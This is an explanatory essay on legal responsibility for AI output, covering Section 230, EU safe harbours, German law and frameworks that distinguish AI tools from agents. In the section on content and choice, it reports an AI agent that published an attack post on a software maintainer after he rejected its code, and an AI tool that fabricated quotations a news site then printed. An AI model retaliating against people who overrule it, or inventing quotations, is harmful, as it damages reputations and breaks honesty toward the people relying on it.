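# Host or speaker: when the deployer of an AI system is responsible for what it shows, says and does

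## Hosts, distributors and speakers

Defamation is the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Courts first had to settle who is responsible for words that pass through several hands in defamation cases. The writer is responsible, and so, usually, is the newspaper that prints the words. The shop that sells the newspaper usually is not, and the telephone company that carries a call in which a reader repeats the story almost never is. From the 1990s on, legislatures in the United States and Europe adapted these degrees of responsibility to the internet in different forms, and lawyers still use them when an AI system shows, says or does something harmful. Such a system may rank other people's pages, condense them, answer a question in newly generated sentences, or place an order. Its deployer is the company that uses it and offers it to the public. Whether the deployer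 counts as carrying someone else's material or speaking for itself often shapes the start of a lawsuit but less often determines the outcome.

### The telephone company, the bookshop and the newspaper

As a carrier, a telephone company connects any paying customer, has no say in what callers tell each other and does not listen in. New York's highest court held in *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974) that the company had not published the recorded messages that a customer played to callers over leased equipment. The opposite rule would have pushed the company to police its customers' calls.

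At the other end, a newspaper's editors choose what to print and can check or refuse it. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), an overview written for members of the US Congress, gives the ordinary rule that anyone who repeats a libel is as liable as if they had published it first. A newspaper that prints a reader's defamatory letter is therefore liable for the letter as well as for its own articles. This report calls the newspaper a speaker, meaning a party to whom the law attributes a statement as its own. American judges and statutes often use the term "publisher" instead.

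A bookshop falls between a host and a speaker. Its owner chooses the stock but cannot read all of it, and the law holds such a distributor liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, what is wrong with a particular title. In the United States this rule has a constitutional basis. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller under an ordinance that punished possessing an obscene book even if the seller did not know its contents. Under such an ordinance, careful booksellers would sell only books they had read, and the public would lose access to the rest.

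### Two online services and an awkward result

CompuServe, an early online service, carried an electronic newsletter called Rumorville. One outside firm wrote it and another managed the forum where it appeared. A competitor of the newsletter sued CompuServe, saying that Rumorville had defamed it. In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), Judge Leisure of the Southern District of New York compared the service with a library, a bookshop or a newsstand. CompuServe could decline to carry a publication, but once it had agreed to carry one it had little or no control over the text, which went live as soon as the writers uploaded it. The test was therefore whether CompuServe "knew or had reason to know" of the statements. There was no evidence that it did, and CompuServe won without a trial.

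In the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *The CompuServe Case* (1992), Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the digital-rights group, welcomed the decision. He argued that readers expect a publisher to review everything before it appears, but don't expect this of a bookseller or a service where users post freely. He mentioned the company Prodigy in passing as an exception.

Prodigy had at least two million subscribers and marketed itself as the family-oriented network. Its software screened postings for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" under contract could delete notes that broke its guidelines. When a user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of "major criminal fraud" in a share offering, the brokerage sued for libel. Prodigy relied on *Cubby* and argued that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day by hand. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Ain of the Supreme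 Court of New York, a trial court despite its name, agreed that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookshops and libraries. But he held that Prodigy was a publisher because of its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control".

Together, the two rulings meant that a service faced less legal risk if it did not review the content it carried. CompuServe had not read Rumorville and was liable only for what it knew about, but Prodigy had deleted some messages and so became liable for all the ones it left up. Justice Ain anticipated this objection and thought the market would solve the problem, because customers who wanted a supervised network would pay enough to cover the extra legal risk, but Congress disagreed.

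In a less famous part of the ruling, the judge found that the Money Talk Board Leader was Prodigy's legal agent, that is, a person who acts on another's behalf and under the other's control. Their contract stated that he was not Prodigy's employee, representative or agent, but the judge based his finding on the control Prodigy had over him and wrote that "talismanic language" does not determine the matter. A company that disclaims whatever its chatbot tells customers is relying on similar wording.

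### Section 230, and what Zeran did to the bookshop

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden proposed the text that became Section 230 of the Communications Act, and Congress passed it in 1996. According to the conference report, one of the section's specific purposes was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*. Under its central sentence, subsection (c)(1), courts may not treat anyone who provides or uses an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from another source (an "information content provider" in the statute's terms).

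American courts break this sentence into three requirements. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, restated them in November in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026). The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information at issue must come from another information content provider. If any of the three is missing, the defendant loses the protection for that claim.

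Courts read "interactive computer service" so broadly that whether a defendant provides one rarely decides a case. The Congressional Research Service lists search engines, social networks, web hosts, libraries and employers who give staff access to a computer network as examples.

More depends on whether a claim treats the defendant as a publisher, and judges consider that question separately for each theory of liability. *Doe*, a non-precedential Ninth Circuit decision, shows how this works. The plaintiff sued Meta over sex trafficking on Instagram. The court held that Section 230 barred her claims that Meta had failed to keep traffickers off the platform, to check ages and identities at sign-up, and to warn users of a general danger, because all of these concerned Meta's decisions about whose material to carry. Her claim that Instagram lacked an adequate way to report trafficking survived,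 since Meta could improve its reporting tool without having to monitor what users post.

The remaining requirement, that the information come from someone else, matters most for AI. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because of the words "in part", a service that helps create a statement can lose the shield for it even if someone else began it. American courts generally decide this by asking whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

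Subsection (c)(2) separately protects services that remove, in good faith, material they find objectionable. The statute has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law, so copyright disputes follow other rules.

Section 230 mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors, and the first appeal to test it concerned that omission. An unidentified user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts celebrating the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran's home number and "ask for Ken". Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement, received threatening calls and complained to AOL. AOL removed it, but a similar one appeared. In the Fourth Circuit's *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), he argued that even if AOL no longer counted as a publisher, it was still a distributor, like a bookseller, and became liable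 once he had notified it of the problem.

Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected this on two grounds. First, a distributor is liable for defamation only because it, too, publishes the defamatory matter, so the word "publisher" in the statute covers distributors. Second, liability on notice would defeat the statute's purpose, because a service that risked a lawsuit with every complaint would delete material without checking whether the complaint was justified, and would have a reason not to look for bad material. Other federal appeals courts largely followed him. Justice Clarence Thomas has since suggested that Section 230 may leave distributor liability intact. In *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), the Fourth Circuit itself narrowed what counts as treating a service as a publisher, but the basic rule of *Zeran* still stands.

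In the United States, *Zeran* ended distributor liability for online material, which had been a middle position between host and speaker. A service keeps its protection against a defamation claim even if it knows a user's post is false and leaves it up, but it has no protection if it helped write the post. Liability therefore depends heavily on who created the words.

### The European version

European Union law kept the middle position in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which retained, with small changes, three exemptions from a 2000 EU directive. Each is a safe harbour, a rule that shields a service from liability for other people's material if the service meets certain conditions.

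Article 4 covers the "mere conduit", such as an internet access provider. The provider is not liable for what it transmits if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify the information. Article 5 covers caching, the automatic and temporary storage of copies to speed up delivery. To avoid liability, the provider must leave the information unaltered, respect the conditions of access and the usual rules for updating, and promptly remove its copy once it learns that the original has gone from the network or that an authority has ordered its removal.

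Article 6, which matters most for platforms, covers hosting, the storage of information at a user's request. A host is exempt while it has no actual knowledge of illegal content. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it gains such knowledge, it keeps the exemption only if it acts expeditiously to remove the content or block access to it. The exemption does not apply if the user acts under the host's authority or control, and it does not stop a court from ordering the host to end an infringement.

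If Zeran had sued under these rules, his complaint would have given AOL knowledge of the first advertisement, and AOL's exemption for that advertisement would have depended on how quickly it acted. He would have had more difficulty holding AOL liable for the later copies, because Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor. Article 7 addresses Prodigy's problem by providing that a service does not lose its exemption merely because it searches for illegal content in good faith and on its own initiative. A service can lose the exemption by taking an active role of a kind that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it.

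German law also distinguishes direct from indirect interferers, based on the right to demand that an interference with one's rights stop. A direct interferer (*unmittelbarer Störer*) commits the violation itself, either with its own statement or by adopting someone else's. Adopting content (*Zu-eigen-Machen*) means presenting it so that a reasonable reader takes it for the presenter's own. An indirect interferer (*mittelbarer Störer*) only contributes to a violation by others, and a court can issue an injunction against it only if it has neglected a reasonable duty to check.

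The Federal Court of Justice spelled out that duty in a 2011 case about Google's blog service, Blogspot. A host need not examine posts in advance. When a complaint is specific enough that the violation would be easy to recognize if the alleged facts were true, the host must forward it to the blogger. If the blogger does not reply within a reasonable time, the host must delete the post. If the blogger gives a substantial answer, the host passes it back and may ask the complainant for evidence. The host thus relays information between two people who each know more about the facts than it does. This procedure requires an author the host can contact, and machine-written text may not have one.

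### Attribution comes before liability

Attribution and liability are easily confused. Attribution is the decision that a statement or act counts as a particular party's own. Liability is the further decision that this party must pay for it or stop. Safe harbours mostly concern attribution. A company can lose safe harbour protection because the words are judged to be its own, or because of what it did once it had notice of them, but the plaintiff must still prove the case.

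In an American defamation suit, the plaintiff must show that the statement was false, that it was about the plaintiff, that it reached someone else, that it did harm (which the law sometimes presumes) and that the defendant was at fault. A private person must usually show at least negligence, while a public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Both standards are awkward to apply to a sentence that no employee saw before it appeared.

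In *Stratton Oakmont*, Justice Ain decided that Prodigy was a publisher and that the Board Leader was its agent, but did not decide whether anyone had been libelled. According to *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1995), the brokerage dropped its $200 million suit that October. Its founder, Jordan Belfort, and its president, Daniel Porush, pleaded guilty to securities fraud a few years later, so Prodigy might have been able to defend the statements as true.

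The Congressional Research Service describes a clearer case, in which a federal appeals court held in 2019 that Section 230 did not protect Amazon from a claim over a defective product sold on its marketplace, but that Amazon was not liable anyway. The *Doe* court likewise did not decide whether the claim that had survived Section 230 was legally valid, and told the trial judge to consider that next. The recitals of the EU's Digital Services Act state explicitly that its exemptions are not a basis for holding anyone liable.

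Attribution also works item by item. A newspaper is the speaker of its website's articles and the host of the comments, often on the same page. In 2015 an Illinois appeals court applied Section 230 to a letter to the editor on a newspaper's website, although the republisher's rule would have covered the same letter in print. When a search page puts a machine-written paragraph above a list of links, a court need not treat the paragraph and the links the same way.

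### How early the shield works

Lawsuits cost money long before judgment, so it matters when a host can use its defence as well as how much it covers. Thousands of plaintiffs, including states and school districts, are suing Meta, claiming that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in young people. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims in part and let others proceed. Meta appealed at once. A defendant must ordinarily wait for the final judgment, but can appeal immediately when waiting would destroy the right at stake, such as a right not to stand trial. Meta argued that Section 230 gives it that right.

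The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument on 10 August in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), generally known as *California v. Meta*, and dismissed the appeal. Judge Nguyen wrote for the panel that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit.

Meta's best textual argument relied on subsection (e)(3), which provides that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. Meta argued that since the second half already rules out liability, the first half should rule out the lawsuit itself. The panel answered that Congress may have included both to be safe, or to cover injunctions as well as damages, and that Congress grants immunity from suit expressly when it wants to, as in its statute on emergency medical countermeasures. The court conceded that its earlier opinions had sometimes used the phrase "immunity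 from suit" for Section 230, but said that none had decided this question. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have decided it, reached the same result in 2016.

In her EFF post *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), Cope objects that the panel made half a sentence of the statute redundant. She also cites *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which a larger bench of the same court wrote that Section 230 must protect websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". Meta can afford those battles, she argues, but a small message board will delete its users' posts to avoid them. Mike Masnick makes a similar argument in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), where he says the point of the law was to end bad lawsuits early.

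The *Roommates* sentence is a real difficulty, and the panel did not address it despite citing the case several times. But *Roommates* was about how far the shield reaches, and nobody in that case had asked whether a refusal to dismiss could be appealed immediately. The new ruling also has a narrower effect than its critics suggest. A trial judge can still dismiss a case at the start, and can permit an early appeal, which Meta sought and failed to get for another group of claims. The ruling hurts defendants who have an arguable claim to the shield but whose trial judge rules against them. An AI company that invokes Section 230 for text its own system composed is likely to be one of them, and it may have to disclose internal documents, and perhaps go through a trial, before a higher court considers the point.

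### Four parties

In *Cubby*, *Stratton Oakmont* and *Zeran*, a person had written the offending words, and the plaintiffs argued that someone else was also responsible for them. When an AI system produces the words, there may be no human author, so the dispute over responsibility has to be between other parties.

When a hotel-booking site adds a chatbot to its pages, the company that built the underlying model is the developer. The booking site, which uses the model under its own name, is the deployer. The traveller who types in a question is the user. If the chatbot falsely tells the traveller that an innkeeper has a conviction for fraud, the innkeeper is the affected third party.

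One company can fill two of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, but only the developer when another business builds its model into a product. The user's role can also change. A traveller who coaxes the accusation out of the chatbot and then posts it under his own name has become a speaker. Unlike the innkeeper, the traveller chose to use the service, saw whatever warnings it displayed and probably accepted its terms. A disclaimer on the booking site therefore cannot bind the innkeeper by contract, though it may affect how a reader would take the chatbot's words.

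The booking site might say that the accusation was information provided by another, the developer. The developer could reply that it never wrote or saw the sentence, and that the traveller's question and some web page led to it. Section 230 defines an information content provider as a "person or entity", and the law treats a model as neither. If the sentence has a provider, it must be the developer, the deployer, the user or whoever wrote the material the model drew on.

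## Tools and agents, and why they do not line up with hosts and speakers

AI researchers also distinguish tools from agents. A tool returns an output, such as a suggested route, and leaves the next step to a person. An agent pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world as it goes, for example by booking the trip. This distinction does not match the one between hosts and speakers, because how much a system can do by itself is a separate matter from where its words come from. A court therefore cannot look at the type of system and skip the harder question of who provided a particular sentence.

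### Degrees of agency

The older use of "tool" comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about dangerous AI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool AI" and an "agent AI". Both would calculate which action best achieves a measurable aim. In the definitions that *Tools versus agents* quotes, the tool would then summarize the calculation for a person, including the alternatives, while the agent would carry out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, in a passage that *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints.

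Karnofsky thought that some existing software could run as an agent, but that all of it could easily be set up as a tool. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its top candidates with a score for each. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern traces the idea to a 2011 discussion.

Later researchers replaced this single step, from advising to acting, with several scales. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

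- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed it to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions that reach far ahead.

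Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a researcher types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic. The researcher no longer has to say which papers are relevant, and may no longer be able to. Chan and colleagues set no threshold at which a system becomes an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which catalogues such systems, found no widely accepted definition and adopted their four characteristics instead.

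Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy runs from level 0, where the system can do only what the person directing it dictates, to level 5, where it needs no oversight. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, gets a 2 for both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to a browser and other software gets a 3 for both, and a Waymo driverless car gets a 4. AlphaGo also gets a 3 for autonomy but only a 1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a game of Go. These scores are the researchers' own judgments, and the two language models are old. But the same underlying model still moves up the scales when someone connects it to new software, so the deployer partly decides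 how much of an agent it is offering.

This fits the view in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) that autonomy is a design decision. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to run without its user's involvement, and names five levels after the user's role. To show how the levels differ, it uses the example of one agent, with the same model and software at every level, that is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

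An *operator* plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms and summarizes a page on request. A *collaborator* divides the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them. A *consultant* comments on the agent's plan and draft but cannot edit either. An *approver* hears from the agent only when the agent needs a password or a go-ahead. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels for companies that build their own agents. It traces the idea of graded automation to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. Most AI agents still fall short of the top level, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests.

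The three groups define autonomy and agency differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one part of agency. Chan and colleagues separate the two, and say that many factory robots have autonomy but no agency, because they work unattended but affect only the product in front of them. For Feng and colleagues, a program that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. The scales all help people judge how closely to supervise a system and what harm to expect from it, but none of them records who composed its output.

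### The argument for matching them

The argument for matching tools with hosts and agents with speakers is that a tool only carries out a person's will, just as a host only carries a person's words. Neither adds anything of its own, so on this argument the deployer of a tool should have a host's protection, and the person who used the tool is responsible for any harm. An agent adds something of its own because it decides how to reach the goal and acts without waiting for permission. Its deployer should therefore be responsible for what it does, as a speaker is for what they say.

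The law gives this some support. The EU's Digital Services Act exempts internet access providers from liability only if they do not decide what to send or to whom, and an agent may decide both. The example from Feng and colleagues also seems to fit, since the agent writes more of the report as the user makes fewer of the decisions. But their task is writing, where deciding what to include and composing the text are nearly the same job, and in other tasks the two are separate.

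The premise about tools fails because, although a person decides whether to follow a tool's advice, somebody else may have decided what that advice would be. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, imagines a coffee retailer that pays the engineers of a car navigation system to misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. The system is a tool by any of these definitions, since it gives directions and leaves the driving to a person. Yet it does what the retailer wants without the driver knowing.

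The law defines a host as a service that carries other people's words, but hosts also make many choices about those words. Neither Section 230 nor the Digital Services Act takes away a host's protection merely because it screens them. So a company can exercise a good deal of judgment and remain a host, and an agent's deployer does not become a speaker merely because the agent makes decisions.

The weakest step is the one from "adds no will" to "adds no words". A chatbot on a hotel-booking site may have no power to book, pay or post anything, which puts it near the bottom of every scale of agency. It can still tell a traveller that an innkeeper has a conviction for fraud, in a sentence that the traveller did not write and that appears on no web page. Google Maps, the standard example of a tool and the one Karnofsky uses, also produces content that nobody else wrote. Nickel uses it to show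 that a machine can compose a message, because it can produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human being had ever considered. He contrasts it with a thermometer, whose designer can predict the reading from the temperature alone.

A low agency score can be misleading about the risk of defamation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system's efficacy lower when it affects the world only through people who read its output. This makes sense for a system that might open a valve or spend money, because a person who reads the output can still stop the harm. But a false statement always damages a reputation through the people who hear it, and the damage has happened once they believe it.

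The claim that agents line up with speakers fails too. Suppose a user writes a restaurant review and tells an agent to post it, word for word, on a particular site. The agent may have to open a browser, log in, find the right form, recover from an error and submit the text. It plans, takes several steps and changes something without a human in between, so it scores well above the chatbot on agency. But the user formed the opinion, chose the words and decided to publish them. A user can be just as exact about a purchase by specifying the product, the seller and the highest acceptable price, which is why *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a lawsuit over an AI shopping agent, depends on more than the agent's ability to act.

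The legal sense of "agent" adds to the confusion because a legal agent acts under someone else's control, whereas an AI system counts as more of an agent the less anyone directs it. Prodigy's Board Leader was the company's legal agent because Prodigy controlled him. A high autonomy score is therefore no evidence of legal agency and, if anything, counts against it. But it doesn't rule out legal agency, because Feng and colleagues measure how independent a system is of its user, and a deployer may tightly control a system that its users cannot steer at all.

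### Content and choice

The first question is who supplied the content, meaning the words, the images or the terms of an order. A separate question is who decided that this content should reach these people, or that this act should happen. The examples below are simplified so that each answer is either a person or the system.

| | A person made the choice | The system made the choice |
|---|---|---|
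| **A person supplied the content** | An agent posts a user's review, word for word, on the site the user specified | A video service puts a stranger's video in front of a viewer who did not ask for it |
| **The system supplied the content** | A news site publishes quotations that an AI system invented | An agent writes an attack on a stranger and publishes it unprompted |

Both examples in the bottom row come from one incident in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. A post accusing him of "gatekeeping" then appeared on the agent's website. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations attributed to his blog that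 he had never written. He guesses that an AI system could not read the blog, which blocks such systems, and made up plausible quotations instead. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

The system that produced the false quotations was a tool. It could not publish anything. People put the quotations into their own article and published it. Few would doubt that Ars Technica was the speaker of that article, however the quotations were produced.

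The agent's post is harder to classify. The Decoder reported that the agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February, called the project a "social experiment", and said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared. He had an obvious reason to say so. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents, contained a great deal of activity by humans posing as agents, which is another reason for caution.

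Shambaugh considers two explanations. Someone may have told the agent to write the attack, or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the behaviour may have grown out of the file that sets the agent's personality, which includes the default instruction to "have opinions" and which the agent can rewrite. He thinks it makes little difference which is true, and he is right from the target's side, but it makes a large difference for attribution. If the operator ordered the attack, the example moves one column to the left, and the operator is in much the same position as someone who hires a writer to attack an enemy. In either case the system composed the text, so the example stays in the bottom row.

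A standing instruction to retaliate would fit neither column, because the operator would have chosen the policy but not the victim. A careless approval would not fit either. Feng and colleagues worry that users whose only job is to approve an agent's actions will stop paying attention and approve everything. Such a user formally makes the choice, though the system has determined nearly all of it.

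The right-hand column also leaves open who is responsible, because a system cannot pay damages or obey an injunction. Responsibility could fall on whoever set the system's goal, connected it to the software it used, or let it run. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system an agent does not shift moral responsibility from people to the system. They compare the people behind it with an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. That comparison concerns the employer's own fault, though, and a court could find a deployer negligent without treating the agent's words as the deployer's own.

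### Producing words, composing them and being committed to them

The bottom row raises another problem, because the word "speaker" covers several roles. The sociologist Erving Goffman separates them in "Footing", an essay first published in 1979 and included in *Forms of Talk* (1981). The *animator* is the body or "talking machine" that produces the words. The *author* chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The *principal* is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to what they say. Sidnell, in *Reframing Footing*, finds that Goffman's idea of footing covers a bewildering range of phenomena, but regards this division of the speaker as its core.

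In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles, so nobody notices the difference between them. The difference becomes clear when someone reads out another person's deposition or retells what someone else said. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a story in which Ann repeats a remark by her husband, Don. Ann is the animator, but Don is the author and is being held to account for the remark.

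An interpreter at a press conference is a hard case for the definition of the author, because the interpreter speaks and chooses the English words, but the sentiments come from the minister, who is the principal. Goffman adds that the minister may be reading a speech that someone else wrote. As long as the interpreter is accurate, nobody treats the interpreter as a speaker in the sense that matters to a lawsuit. If the minister expresses regret and the interpreter mistranslates it as an admission of guilt, listeners will still think the minister has committed himself to the admission, although its content came only from the interpreter.

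Nickel treats machine translators and summarizers the same way as an accurate interpreter. He classes them as media because their function is to convey existing messages and they draw no inferences beyond their sources. That was a fair description of the summarizers he had in mind in 2013, which picked out important sentences and tidied them up. It does not fit a system that writes new sentences and can make claims its sources do not contain. This difficulty underlies judgments from Munich and Berlin on AI summaries.

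In the reverse case, a ghostwriter writes most of a politician's memoir but neither delivers the words nor takes responsibility for them. The politician does both by putting his or her name on the cover, and cannot escape a libel claim by proving that somebody else wrote the chapter. A person who sends an AI-drafted letter under his or her own name is in the same position. Someone can therefore be the legal speaker of words without having composed them.

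A parrot is an animator with no commitment to what it says. If its owner taught it an insult, the owner chose the words and may well be the principal. If it picked up the insult from the television, nobody in the room is the principal. Critics of language models have often compared them to parrots. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes an influential description from 2021 of such a model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Whatever the merits of that description, a model that stitches words together differs from a parrot because its sentence may be new, in which case there is no earlier speaker to find.

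In the hotel example, the booking site delivers the accusation against the innkeeper by displaying it. The model selects the words and, as far as anyone can tell, the sentiment as well. The model cannot be the principal, which is the role that matters most for attribution. *ChatGPT og afsenderroller* (Larsen 2024), a Danish article that applies Goffman's roles to ChatGPT, describes the author as the person or entity responsible for the content. Goffman's own definition of the author is narrower and leaves commitment to the principal. It suits a machine better, because a machine can select words but cannot be held to them.

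Nickel reaches a similar division through a different argument. He argues that a system can give a statement its content and form, but only a person or a company can be responsible for it, if anyone is. He calls this "proxy speech" and compares it to a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour. Lisa chooses the brand and does the talking, but Bart is responsible for the purchase. The deployer is in Bart's position because it sent the system to deal with others. Nickel expects some companies to deny this responsibility. In his example, a company's automated system sells airline tickets at outdated prices, and the company then claims that the sales do not bind it because they did not reflect its intentions.

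The analogy is strongest for transactions like these, which the company set up the system to carry out. It helps the innkeeper less. Nickel holds Bart responsible "so long as Lisa did her job adequately". If she had told the other customers that the shopkeeper was a thief, few people would say that Bart had said it.

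## Four tests of authorship

Courts had to decide when a carrier of content becomes its author long before companies put language models on their websites. They developed four tests, each in a different field of law. American judges applying Section 230 ask whether the operator materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The Court of Justice of the European Union asks whether a host played an active role when it decides whether the host keeps its safe harbour. German courts ask whether a site has adopted its users' content, and EU trade mark law has a related rule. Under American copyright law, only the party whose own act made the copy is directly liable. A ruling under one test does not bind a court that applies another. Because the tests measure different things, the same sentence on the same web page can count as the operator's own under two of them but not under the other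 two.

### Causing the unlawfulness

The word "development" in Section 230's phrase "creation or development" is hard to interpret, because a broad reading covers almost anything a website does and a narrow one adds nothing to "creation". The leading interpretation comes from *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), in which an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit held that a service develops unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct".

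Roommate, the company behind the site, matched people who had spare rooms with people who wanted one. It had about 150,000 active listings. Before searching or posting, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and then say what they would accept in a roommate on the same three points. They chose most of their answers from menus. The site displayed the answers on a profile page and used them to filter searches and email alerts, so a gay man would not see or receive alerts about rooms whose owners had ruled out gay men. Users could also write in an optional blank box at the end, labelled "Additional Comments". Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that all of these features broke laws against housing discrimination.

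The court judged the parts of the site separately. Roommate had no immunity for the questions, the profiles built from the answers or the filtering, because it had forced users to supply the allegedly discriminatory information. Some entries in the comment box were much cruder than anything in the menus, such as one from a user who was "NOT looking for black muslims". Roommate was still immune for the comment box because it had published the comments as written and had not prompted anyone to discriminate.

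Chief Judge Kozinski illustrated the rule with an editor who receives a message saying that somebody "did not steal the artwork". The editor keeps the legal protection after correcting the spelling or trimming the length, but loses it by removing the word "not", because that edit creates the libel even though it is a smaller change than cutting three paragraphs. Protection therefore depends on whether the service's own contribution is what makes the content unlawful, and the amount it has written is a poor guide. A dating site could use the same menus as Roommate without losing protection, since it may lawfully ask people their sex and religion.

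Judge McKeown, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that this mixes up immunity and liability, because a judge has to form a view of what is unlawful about the content in order to decide whether the defendant is shielded from a lawsuit about it. A later ruling in the case supported her objection. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that the housing discrimination laws do not cover the choice of a roommate, so Roommate won, although it had already lost its shield for contributing to the content's supposed illegality.

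The 2008 opinion also protected "neutral tools", a phrase that later defendants have relied on heavily. The Ninth Circuit's *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group, Inc.* (2019) concerned Experience Project, an anonymous social network with groups such as "I like dogs" and "I Love Heroin". Machine-learning software recommended groups to users based on their posts, and the site emailed them when someone wrote in a group they were active in. Wesley Greer, who had become addicted to opioids after a doctor overprescribed them, asked in a heroin group where he could buy some in Jacksonville. The site notified him when a dealer posted there. In August 2015 he bought heroin from the dealer, not knowing that it contained fentanyl, and died the next day.

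His mother argued that the recommendations and notifications were the company's own editorial decisions. The court disagreed, calling them "tools meant to facilitate the communication and content of others". Users had written in blank boxes, nobody had required them to mention drugs, and the company had added nothing to what made the posts harmful.

A student note in the Golden Gate University Law Review, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group, Inc*, accepts the result but argues that the court never properly defined "content-neutral". The law professor Eric Goldman, in *A Significant Section 230 Defense Win in the Ninth Circuit*, objects to the word for another reason. He argues that publishing is never neutral, so a court that takes neutrality seriously could deny Section 230 protection to any publisher it chooses. The idea of a neutral tool is easiest to apply to software that shows people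 what others have written, and it gives little help with software that produces words of its own.

In the Fourth Circuit's *Tyrone Henderson, Sr. v. The Source for Public Data, L.P.* (2022), the defendant wrote some of the words but got the facts from others. Public Data collected criminal, voting, driving and other public records, put them into its own format and allegedly sold 50 million searches and reports a year. According to the plaintiffs, it replaced the details of criminal charges with its own short summaries and left out how the cases had ended. One plaintiff, Robert McBride, did not get a job that required a background check. The report suggested that he had been convicted of every offence listed, although prosecutors had dropped several of the charges.

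Every fact in the report came from somebody else's records. The trial judge therefore treated the material as a third party's and ruled for the company, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Fourth Circuit Addresses Whether the CDA Bars Fair Credit Reporting Act Claims*. The appeals court reversed. At that stage the court had to accept the plaintiffs' account, which was that the records were accurate when Public Data received them and misleading when the company sold them.

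The company had a good argument from *Zeran*, where the same court had listed altering content among a publisher's protected functions. Judge Richardson answered that *Zeran* meant changes of form. Nobody would call a kidnapper a magazine's editor for cutting letters out of it to make a ransom note, though he has, in a sense, altered its content.

Goldman (2022), in *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230*, called the opinion "terrible" and thought it overwrote core parts of the older case. The criticism has some force, because every summary leaves things out, and a line between form and substance gives plaintiffs an argument in most cases about summaries. But the court required the omission to produce the falsehood that the plaintiff complained of. It also approved an earlier decision about a gossip site whose operator had written his own comment underneath a user's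 defamatory post. The operator was responsible for his comment but not for the user's post.

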